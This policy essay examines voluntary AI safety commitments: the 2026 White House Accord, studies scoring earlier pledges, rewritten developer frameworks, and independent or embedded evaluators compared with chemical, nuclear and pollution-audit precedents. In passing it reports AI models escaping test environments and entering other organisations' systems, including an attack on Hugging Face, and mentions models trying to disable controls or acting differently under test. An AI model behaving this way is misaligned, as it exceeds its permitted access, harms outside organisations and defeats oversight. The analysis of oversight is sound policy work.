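The Accord started as a draft from Meta. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, cites reports that Mark Zuckerberg discussed the idea with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner, then worked on principles with Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Zuckerberg circulated a text before the White House lunch of 29 September 2026. Huang and administration officials helped shape the text, and the signing came about a week after the dinner.

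The text runs to one page, plus a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers, which companies should set up if they train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. The company should also make sure its models do not break into other systems.
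2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The clause on breaking into systems clearly stems from incidents that developers had already disclosed. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents.

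Suppose this happens again at a company with all four layers. The controls should detect the unusual traffic and cut the connection. If they don't, the internal team should find out why, perhaps by staging an escape to see whether the alarm sounds. The auditor examines the records and may discover that the team has tested the alarm on only one of the company's five test environments. The committee reads this and tells the chief executive to fix it. Banks arrange their risk controls similarly, but a bank's regulator can read the reports and punish the bank, whereas the Accord contains no further step if the board committee ignores the auditor.

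Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed. Microsoft and Amazon did not, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos were at the lunch. This matters because many businesses buy AI models through Microsoft or Amazon. Both companies had signed the 2023 and Seoul commitments and published frameworks under the latter, so not signing this time doesn't mean they do no safety work.

The signers disagreed about how much they had achieved. Zuckerberg and Anthropic's Dario Amodei each called the Accord "a start". Basu reported that David Sacks, by then a Trump adviser on AI, treated it as close to the finished job. The Accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

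### Five deadlines and what they leave open

The Accord had no dates in September, but the companies agreed on some when they met the administration's task force on 3 December. Stan lists them from the White House statement.

| Deadline | Promise | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | How large it is, and whether it can stop a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the audit must finish, and who may read it |
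| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | How soon the controls must work |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | Who decides what the minimum is |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors check whether the company is complying | What follows if the committee finds a failure |

These dates are an improvement because by New Year's Day anyone will be able to ask each company who its auditor is. But a company that signs a contract on 30 December will have met the deadline even if the auditor doesn't report until 2028, or never reports. Under the Accord, the auditor's report goes to the board committee, and companies don't promise to show it to customers, the government or the public.

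The order of the tasks is also odd. The auditor arrives a month before the company needs to have minimum standards for the auditor to apply. The board committee is supposed to review compliance by the day those standards are due, so it may well meet before anyone has audited anything. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the softer wording of this last promise, that each company "will aim to" have the committee meet.

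Even the auditor's job has become less clear. In September, it was to assess whether a company's controls worked. Under the December statement, the internal team and the auditor "monitor model safety", which could mean watching the models themselves. Checking procedures once a year requires quite different staff from watching a model every day. Companies could clarify the role by publishing the auditor's instructions.

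### Scoring the 2023 promises

Nobody can yet say how well companies will keep the Accord, but there is a careful study of how well they kept its predecessor, the 2023 White House commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signers on what they had disclosed by 31 December 2024.

The researchers could not score the promises as written, because the White House had not defined what would count as keeping them. They therefore broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the wording of the commitments. The seventh promise shows how this worked. In a single sentence, companies "commit generally" to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing safety research, advancing privacy, protecting children and managing risks. The researchers turned this into four questions:

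- Does the company empower its trust and safety teams?
- Does it advance AI safety research?
- Does it take steps to advance privacy?
- Does it take steps to protect children?

"Empower" is still vague, so the researchers wrote a test for it. A company passes if it publicly identifies such a team and its documents indicate that the team has adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. The test for protecting children was more generous, because the researchers gave credit for a constructive step even if the company's other conduct worked against the goal. Meta earned the point by working with two child protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material.

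The team collected each company's blog posts, technical reports, policies and similar documents, then used Perplexity, an AI search service, to look for more evidence on every company-indicator pair. It accepted only material released by the company, not leaks or press reports. Two researchers independently scored all 480 pairs, giving a source and a quotation for each. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

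Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, which seems generous, since two people ticking boxes at random would have agreed on about half of the pairs. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous promises. If two people with the same documents disagree a quarter of the time about whether a company has kept its word, the company can hardly be sure either.

### What the scores were

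The average score was 53%, and no company got full marks.

| Company | Score | Indicators met, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 25 |
| Anthropic | 80% | 24 |
| Google | 77% | 23 |
| Microsoft | 73% | 22 |
| Amazon | 67% | 20 |
| Meta | 67% | 20 |
| Nine others | 37% to 53% | 11 to 16 |
| Apple | 13% | 4 |

The top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, with a mean of 74%, against 41% for everyone else. The Forum, which publishes technical guidance, may have helped, but its members are also the large companies with the most powerful models and the most people writing about them. Apple signed a year after the first group, so it had less than six months to produce evidence.

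Companies did worst at protecting model weights, averaging 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9% in one place, but the individual companies' scores average 17%.) This promise has three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. Eleven companies met none of them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft met two each, and only Anthropic disclosed an insider-threat programme.

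Rewards for people who report flaws did not do much better, at 34%. This is more worrying than it looks, because a reward works only if people know about it, whereas a company has good reasons to keep quiet about how it guards its weights.

Companies scored highest, 92% on average, on the promise to mark AI-made sound and images. Half of them made no models that produce either, but the researchers still gave them the points. The promise's four indicators could therefore add 13 percentage points to the score of a company to which it did not apply. Without those indicators, a company with 11 points out of 30 would have 7 out of 26, and its score would fall from 37% to 27%.

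Every company published something about its models' capabilities, which is unsurprising because companies also advertise this way. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, because of their agreements with the US testing centre.

### Why a zero may mean silence

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that the company kept its promise. The company may have broken the promise, kept it without telling anyone, or published the evidence somewhere the researchers did not look. Only one of the eight promises, the one on public reporting, committed companies to publish anything.

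OpenAI did not get the point for detecting insider threats, but it would be surprising if a company with so much to steal had no programme for this. Describing such a programme in detail would help a thief, but Anthropic could disclose that it had one without revealing much that a spy could use. Each indicator on model weights was met by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more than they do.

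Some zeros have a different explanation. Meta scored zero for protecting model weights, but it was publishing the weights of its main models for anyone to download. It still had a reason to protect them before release, though a much weaker one than OpenAI had. Several signers, such as Salesforce and Palantir, are mainly known for selling software, not for training frontier models. Wang and colleagues recommend targeting future commitments at particular companies or parts of the industry.

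High scores should be read with similar care. Companies earned points for publishing suitable evidence, and the researchers did not inspect the work behind it. The study also does not measure how much the commitments changed what companies did, because it has no scores from before July 2023 and no comparison group of companies that never signed. A company that scored 80% might have scored the same without signing. The researchers suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to show what they did differently because of it. No such report was required in 2023, and the Accord does not include one.

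An earlier check by MIT Technology Review, which Wang and colleagues discuss, asked the companies directly. Six of the first seven signers answered, and their replies indicated progress on testing and watermarking but less on information sharing and public reporting. The two methods produced broadly similar results, which is reassuring because they have opposite weaknesses. A company can overstate its progress to a journalist, while a review of published material can miss work that a company has not disclosed.

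### Have companies kept the Seoul commitments?

Whether a company published a framework is the easiest part to check. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve of the 20 signers with published frameworks in March 2025, and its list still had twelve names that December. The list included all the leading American developers, so the frameworks covered most of the world's most capable models, but it did not include Samsung, IBM or Mistral.

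xAI met the deadline only in form. Its framework of February 2025 was a draft, applied to unspecified future models, and promised a revised version within three months. The company missed that date and published the final version in August, after it had released Grok 4.

Publication is also weak evidence of a framework's quality. In late 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best element from each of its rivals would have reached only 52%. Those elements were all practices that some AI company had already adopted, so the low scores are not entirely due to the researchers' high standard or to the decades that nuclear power and aviation have had to develop their methods.

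The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger regulation, published two indexes in 2025 with similar results. The best overall grade in each was a C+. DeepSeek and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, failed in the July edition. Like the scores for the White House promises, these grades depend heavily on what companies disclose, and Chinese companies have tended to publish less about safety in English or at all.

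Whether a company follows its own framework is much harder to establish. The best-known dispute concerns Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google made the model available in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published a short account of its safety tests about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promises on transparency. Google maintained that it was meeting its commitments. Both positions are defensible. Customers could not read about the model's risks during those three weeks, but the Seoul text sets no deadline for reporting on a new model, so it is hard to identify a specific breach.

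In other cases the evidence comes out by accident. On the day of the Accord, The New York Times reported on internal OpenAI emails it had seen. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the emails showed executives pressing for faster tests of a model, and the tests then went ahead without adequate security checks. Staff had raised concerns months before OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. Scoring public documents would not have revealed this, and OpenAI had the best score in the study by Wang and colleagues, so we should be cautious about treating a company's paperwork as evidence of its conduct.

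Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the public isn't allowed to read the August 2026 framework for government review. Outsiders therefore can't score companies against it.

### When a company rewrites its own promise

Under the Seoul commitments, each company writes its own framework and can revise it. Several have done so, sometimes making their frameworks stricter and sometimes looser.

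In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked by its Preparedness Framework, choosing to deal with political manipulation mainly through its rules for users. It also added a clause that lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks really had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

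Five months later Google took the opposite approach to persuasion, adding harmful manipulation to its framework as a capability to monitor. Two leading developers had looked at similar evidence and disagreed about whether the same danger belonged in a safety framework. At least one of them was presumably wrong, and the Seoul commitments provide no way to determine which.

Anthropic's changes have attracted more criticism, partly because it had promised more. In May 2025, days before it was due to apply a stricter level of security for the first time, it narrowed the definition of that level so that it no longer had to protect model weights against sophisticated insiders. The change may have been realistic, since very few organisations can stop a skilled employee with legitimate access. But its timing invites the suspicion that Anthropic could not have met the original standard.

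In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the central promise of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which was to stop training more capable models if the company could not put adequate safety measures in place in time. The new version relies more on regular public risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals. It still allows for delay, but under narrower conditions. Anthropic mainly argued that if one careful developer stops while the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the world is no safer.

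This argument is serious and may be right, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it already had well-funded rivals and made the promise anyway. The new policy is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitment to hold back a model whose risks the company can't keep below its own thresholds. Anthropic remains a signatory, and neither the British nor the South Korean government has a procedure for deciding whether it still complies.

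Revising a framework can be reasonable. The 2023 frameworks rested on guesses about models that did not yet exist, and a developer that kept using a test its models had outgrown would be following the text but making its models less safe. The timing of a revision matters, as does whether the company explains it. A company that weakens a threshold a year before any model comes near it is probably correcting a mistake, but the same change a week before a launch looks like an excuse. Developers could remove much of the doubt by publishing a marked-up copy of every revision, giving a few months' notice before weakening anything, and applying the old rules to models already in training.

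### Are the frameworks worth having?

The best argument for voluntary frameworks is speed, because they can do some good while legislators argue. The Accord took about a week to draft and sign, while Congress remained at an impasse over AI law. Duball reports that Speaker Johnson described the principles in an earlier House report on AI as "rendered obsolete" by technical progress. The drawback of moving so fast was that the Accord initially had no dates, and adding any took another nine weeks.

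The flexibility of voluntary frameworks is more valuable than critics tend to admit. Wang and colleagues, who are themselves critical of the companies, note that voluntary measures let developers try different approaches, pursue aims other than avoiding lawsuits, and use one approach in several countries. Nobody has settled how to measure whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen, so a law that required one method in 2024 might have required a poor one. That is a reason to leave the choice of test open, but not a reason for a company to withhold the result or decide after the test what would have counted as failing.

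The frameworks can also set a common minimum standard. A company is at a small disadvantage if it pays for an auditor and its rivals don't, but not if they all pay. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* goes further, treating existing voluntary commitments as building blocks for national rules. That seems right up to a point, since legislators can copy what has already worked. But Microsoft, Amazon and every Chinese developer are outside the Accord, and a signer can meet its December promises whether the auditor it hires is good or merely compliant.

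Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the Accord lets developers define the scope and scale of their own oversight. This is largely true, since each company can choose its auditor, write its minimum standards and appoint the committee that judges whether it has met them. Government testers have repeatedly found flaws that developers' own staff had missed, so outsiders evidently can contribute, despite the usual defence that only developers understand their models well enough to write sensible standards. Trump made a version of this defence to reporters, saying that it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models.

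*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) defines accountability in three parts: others can observe what an organisation does, a competent body can demand an explanation, and that body can impose consequences. Under the Accord, the board committee can observe and demand explanations, at least on paper. It can also impose consequences on staff, but it answers to the same shareholders who profit from an early release. People outside the company can do none of these things. Rost describes voluntary commitments as the weakest design of the six arrangements in the paper, and includes them because they govern the most capable systems in practice.

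Rost also points out that disclosure does not solve the problem of a model behaving differently in tests than in use. A company might keep every promise, publish everything and still be wrong about its model, but this is also true of tests required by law.

Another worry is that voluntary promises take the place of binding ones. In a statement published by Hardin (2026) in *White House working group on AI*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argued that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, wants legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. Supporters can answer that a company can sign a promise now and obey a law later, and that both the 2023 commitments and the Accord anticipate legislation. Although the two are compatible in principle, Trump opposes new federal rules and has presented the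 companies' "tremendous self-policing" as the alternative, so the Accord probably makes a federal law a little less likely in the near term.

That would be a bad trade if the Accord stayed as vague as it is. The companies could fill most of its gaps without waiting for the White House or each other. Any of the six could publish its auditor's name and instructions, set a date for the first report and release a summary with the dangerous details removed. This would cost very little compared with training a model. If none has done it by the spring of 2027, the critics will have a much stronger case.

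## What makes voluntary commitments hold

A company usually signs a voluntary pact because it expects something worse if it refuses. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) presents an economic model of that choice for polluters, but the reasoning applies to any company that promises good behaviour while legislators consider compelling it.

### What a legal threat is worth

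Suppose a proposed AI safety law would cost a developer $100 million in staff, tests and delayed sales, and the government offers a pact instead. If the developer refuses, the law passes with probability p, so refusing costs p × $100 million on average. A developer that cares only about money will accept the pact only if

cost of the pact ≤ p × cost of the law.

If p is 0.3, the pact can cost at most $30 million. If an election then cuts p to 0.05, the limit falls to $5 million, even though the models are just as dangerous.

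The government also gains from a pact if the pact does at least as much good as the law would, multiplied by p, the probability that the law passes. When the law is unlikely, officials therefore settle for less and companies offer less. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) suggests that governments may use voluntary agreements as weak substitutes when political opposition has blocked stronger measures. In such cases, the law was already unlikely when the talks began.

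A low-cost agreement can still be a good one. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) notes that voluntary agreements can cut costs by giving companies more flexibility. If the developer could do everything the law would require for $30 million, a 30% chance of the law passing would be enough to get it to do all of it voluntarily.

The formula covers the decision to sign, but a company must also decide repeatedly whether to keep its word. Suppose it accepts a pact costing $20 million, and p drops to 0.05 before it has spent much of the money. It now risks only $5 million by walking away or, less conspicuously, by doing the work badly. A company that has signed also still has an incentive to lobby against the law, because every cut in p makes the promise cheaper to break.

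The calculation also assumes that the pact removes the threat. If the law still had a 20% chance of passing after everyone signed, the pact would reduce the risk by only ten percentage points, and the developer would pay at most $10 million for it. American developers are in roughly this position, because a pact with the White House doesn't bind state legislatures. But p should include any costly government action, such as the export controls on Fable 5, as well as new laws. While President Trump opposes new federal rules, such actions may be a larger part of the threat than anything in Congress.

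### Free riding

When several companies face the same threatened law, a company that stays out of a voluntary pact still avoids the law if enough others join. If they all reason this way, no pact forms.

In *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, Dawson and Segerson (2000) modelled an industry that must meet a shared pollution target to avoid a tax. They found that some companies still have an incentive to take part. An invented example shows why. Ten developers each face the $100 million law with p at 0.3, so each would pay up to $30 million to avoid it. Legislators will drop the law if the industry spends a total of $108 million on safety.

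If all ten join, each pays $10.8 million. If one leaves, the other nine will still find the pact worth keeping at $12 million each. Companies can keep leaving until four remain, paying $27 million each. If one of the four left, the other three would have to pay $36 million each, which is more than averting the threat is worth to them, and the pact would collapse. So all four stay, even if they resent the six that pay nothing.

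Few companies develop frontier AI, and the largest must know that a pact without them would persuade nobody, so cooperation is easier than in an industry with a thousand firms. But Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the Accord and will still benefit if it delays a law. A more serious problem is that a free rider in AI can gain customers as well as save money, because a developer that tests less can release sooner. The threat of an American law also gives developers that sell nothing in the United States little reason to join.

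### What the formula leaves out

OpenAI let outside assessors into its offices in November 2026, a decision that legal threats alone don't easily explain. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, after details of the Hugging Face attack by OpenAI's systems had alarmed the field and Anthropic had announced a similar programme. Reputation and rivalry seem to have produced that promise, but they may do less to ensure that OpenAI keeps it, because the public pays most attention on the day of the announcement.

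Liability also matters, because victims can sue under existing law, and a developer that ignored precautions its rivals were taking would look negligent in court. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes letting developers opt in to oversight by private bodies that the government authorises and supervises. In return, they would get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. If that protection were worth $20 million to a developer facing a p of 0.05, the developer would accept costs of up to $25 million instead of $5 million. But people harmed by misuse would lose their claim against the developer, so the private bodies would have to prevent more harm than the lawsuits would have.

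Staff are another source of pressure on developers to keep their commitments. Good AI researchers can find another job within days, and some chose their employer partly for its safety promises. They are also likely to be the first to notice a broken promise. But they can only act on what they know, and an employee with valuable shares has a strong reason to keep quiet.

### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry is a good test of these ideas because it ran a large voluntary programme while the law required its plants to report their pollution. In the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The main scandal was the accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. In October 1989 the industry's trade association launched the programme, called Responsible Care, and made every member join.

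The programme had six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes set out which procedures a company should have, but let it choose its own pollution targets. Each year the company graded its own progress and sent the result to the association. A board member described the programme's approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that fell behind, but had never done so by the time King and Lenox (2000) examined the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

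King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and about 160 in 1996. They weighted emissions by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and its branch of the industry, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

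Large firms, firms with well-known names, and firms that polluted heavily for their size and branch of the industry were more likely to be members. In the main comparison, members improved more slowly than non-members, but the gap was no longer statistically significant in an analysis that controlled for fixed differences between firms. The study is therefore good evidence that membership did not help and weaker evidence that it did harm. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so the association could truthfully have cited a large improvement that its programme may have done little to cause.

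Firms in this study chose whether to join the programme. If they joined because they found pollution unusually hard to cut, the programme would look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. For example, local pressure on a company's plant in New Jersey might make the whole company more likely to join, but would not directly change emissions from its plant in Louisiana.

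Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001, and found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to nearly four years of that decline. The exact figure deserves some caution. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used fewer plants and found that membership made no reliable difference on average to pollution per employee. Only some versions of its analysis showed an increase, of 7% to 9%. None of these results suggests that joining made the average member cleaner.

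King and Lenox plausibly explain how a safety programme could make things worse. Membership made good and bad companies look alike, and after an accident a company could cite its membership as evidence that it had followed accepted practice. A dirty company that joined would then face less pressure to clean up. The programme seems to have done better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, estimate that accidents cost the industry $3 billion to $5 billion a year. An explosion destroys the company's own plant, whereas most of the harm from steady pollution falls on other people. AI developers will probably likewise keep promises about protecting their own model weights more reliably than promises about harm to strangers.

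Responsible Care later brought in outside certifiers, and from 2005 every member had to use one, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. The pollution studies end before then, so they are evidence against only the earlier programme. The effect of certification is harder to isolate because the rule covered all members at once, leaving no uncertified members for comparison. King later argued in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance, and that effective ones are backed by either the threat of regulation or pressure from outside groups.

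Frontier AI companies are in an uncomfortably similar position, since they also set their own thresholds and mostly judge their own compliance. One difference should make their commitments more likely to hold. The chemical association had well over a hundred members, so a small one could expect to go unnoticed, which OpenAI hardly can. Two other differences should make AI commitments less likely to hold. Anyone could look up a chemical plant's emissions, but no comparable figure exists for the risk that a model adds, and the compliance scores that researchers give AI companies mostly measure what the companies publish. A chemical company can also cut its pollution and keep selling the same product, whereas an AI model's skill at finding software flaws is both the danger and one of the things customers pay for.

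### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Every operator of a commercial reactor belongs to it. About every two years, a team that includes experienced staff from other utilities inspects each plant, watches people work and rates the plant. The institute keeps the ratings from the public but shares them with the chief executives of the other utilities, so an executive with a badly run plant has to face peers who know about it.

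A bad rating can also cost a utility money. The utilities insure their plants through a mutual company they own together, which considers the institute's ratings when it sets premiums. An insurer has a reason to want honest ratings because it pays for the damage if they are wrong.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backs both with its power to shut down a reactor. King and Lenox report that the institute has twice given the commission its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. They also cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful and called the commission its "regulatory gorilla in the closet". But nobody can be certain how much credit the institute deserves, because every operator joined, leaving researchers no outsiders for comparison, and the government was tightening its own rules in the same years.

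| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Nuclear operators | Frontier AI under the Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 130 to 160 firms out of about 1,500 | All operators | Six companies |
| Competition between members | Strong | Weak, because most utilities had regulated prices and their own territories | Very strong |
| Who checks | The company itself | Staff of other utilities, and the regulator | An auditor the company hires |
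| Worst penalty | Expulsion, which the association had never used | Loss of the right to run the plant | None in the text |

Like the utilities, AI developers each have an interest in how carefully the others work, because a disaster at one company would probably bring strict rules for all of them. But a utility in Georgia lost no customers by teaching a utility in Ohio how to run a reactor. An OpenAI engineer inspecting Google would see what OpenAI most wants to know, and competition law would limit what the two companies could discuss.

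The insurance part would be difficult to copy as well. Insurers know what a reactor costs to replace and have decades of records on what goes wrong. They have no comparable records for a model that helps someone start an epidemic, and the damage could exceed what any insurer could pay. Insurance might work better for smaller, more frequent harms, such as an AI agent that deletes a customer's data. The largest gap is in the regulator's powers, because CAISSI can tell a company that its model is dangerous but has no licence to revoke.

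### Who chooses the inspector, and who pays?

King and Lenox concluded that a voluntary programme may need "informed outsiders" who can impose penalties. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that outside checkers can achieve little if the company being checked hires them.

Since 1996 Gujarat had required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could work for the same factory for at most three consecutive years, and faced a ban if they filed inaccurate reports. But auditors and factory owners told researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors were evidently not taking them.

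Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to change these incentives. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly put half of them under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
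- Engineers from an independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat readings earned more.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and suspiciously many readings fell just below it. The new rules cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one. In response, the plants cut their average pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants.

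The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. The audits also would have done little without a regulator that acted on them. Gujarat's regulator could close a factory or cut off its water and electricity. It kept its harshest penalties for the plants furthest above the limit, and those plants also reduced their pollution the most.

An AI audit is harder to verify than a reading of waste water, because two honest evaluators can look at the same model and disagree about whether it is safe, while two honest engineers who sample the same pipe should get similar numbers. This makes bias harder to catch, since an evaluator who wants to please a client can choose the more comfortable of two defensible conclusions without inventing anything. Random repeat checks would still work for the parts that have a definite answer, such as how often a filter blocks a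 fixed set of requests. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, stresses repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise alongside access.

### The assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded assessor works inside an AI company and can see models during training and how the company makes decisions. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. OpenAI followed on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Both companies chose their own assessors, as plants in Gujarat chose their own auditors before the experiment. The Accord also lets its signers choose the auditors they hire.

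Payment raises the same problem. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, but the staff who do the evaluating might still worry about losing it. METR is a non-profit, which reduces the financial pressure but does not remove social pressure. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that an accountant in the same position would have to withdraw.

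Developers could adopt most of the Gujarat remedy without a new law. The six Accord companies could pay into a common fund, and an independent board could assign evaluators and have a different team repeat a sample of the tests. Random assignment would be difficult for now because few teams are qualified, and METR already works at both companies. But a board could at least stop a company from dropping an evaluator after a critical report. Ball's competing private bodies would need similar protection, and the proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom.

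METR's access at Anthropic is broader than what OpenAI has offered. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack.

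OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen them, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The first point is fair, but *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is right that the arrangement is less than Altman promised, even though the assessors are credible and OpenAI admitted them voluntarily. The restriction on conversations is the most damaging part, because an assessor who can speak only to approved employees could easily miss concerns like those OpenAI staff raised months before the company's models broke into Hugging Face. Full access to Slack would expose a lot of private and irrelevant material, but OpenAI could let assessors search the channels where staff discuss safety and releases.

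A narrow assignment can be useful if it ends in a clear answer. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends starting with a specific safety claim by the developer and trying to prove or disprove it. For instance, a company might claim that its monitoring catches 95% of a model's attempts to disable a control. Six weeks could be enough to test that claim, but it is far too short to decide whether the company is safe.

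**Publication and redaction.** Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, but it can require METR to remove confidential details. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited publication rights, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI can also redact confidential information and ask its assessors to delay publication.

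METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR writes that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

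That is a respectable reason, since publishing the details might speed up the race that worries METR. But METR says much of the withheld evidence could be interpreted in several ways, so readers have to trust its judgement on points where another expert might disagree. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Apollo has a comparable right to explain the limits of its work at OpenAI. Every embedded assessor should insist on such a right, because without it readers can't tell whether a report has been censored.

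**What governments see.** Under a private agreement of this kind, a government sees only the published report unless the agreement provides for more. To see the rest, officials would have to ask the company or use a legal power such as a subpoena. Anthropic's reason for the redactions applies to rival developers, and CAISI is a government testing centre that already handles unreleased models. It could read the full METR report under the same confidentiality rules, and its specialists could say whether they agreed with METR's interpretation. The nuclear institute's referrals to its regulator are a precedent. To guard against leaks and lawsuits, the agreement should name the few officials who may read the report and state what they may use it for.

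An assessor also needs security against dismissal. Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. Gyges objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic would attract criticism if it expelled METR after an unwelcome report, but much less if it waited a few months and let the arrangement lapse. Both would be much harder under a contract with a fixed term of several years, the money paid in advance to a third party, and no right to cancel except for a breach of security.

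## From voluntary framework to law

A good contract can stop a company from dismissing its assessor, but only if the company agrees to sign it. Laws also bind companies that wouldn't agree. Most current frontier AI laws attach a penalty to a promise that developers had already made.

### How a promise becomes binding

The most direct way to make voluntary safety frameworks binding is a statute like California's SB 53, under which a company breaks the law if it ignores the framework it has published.

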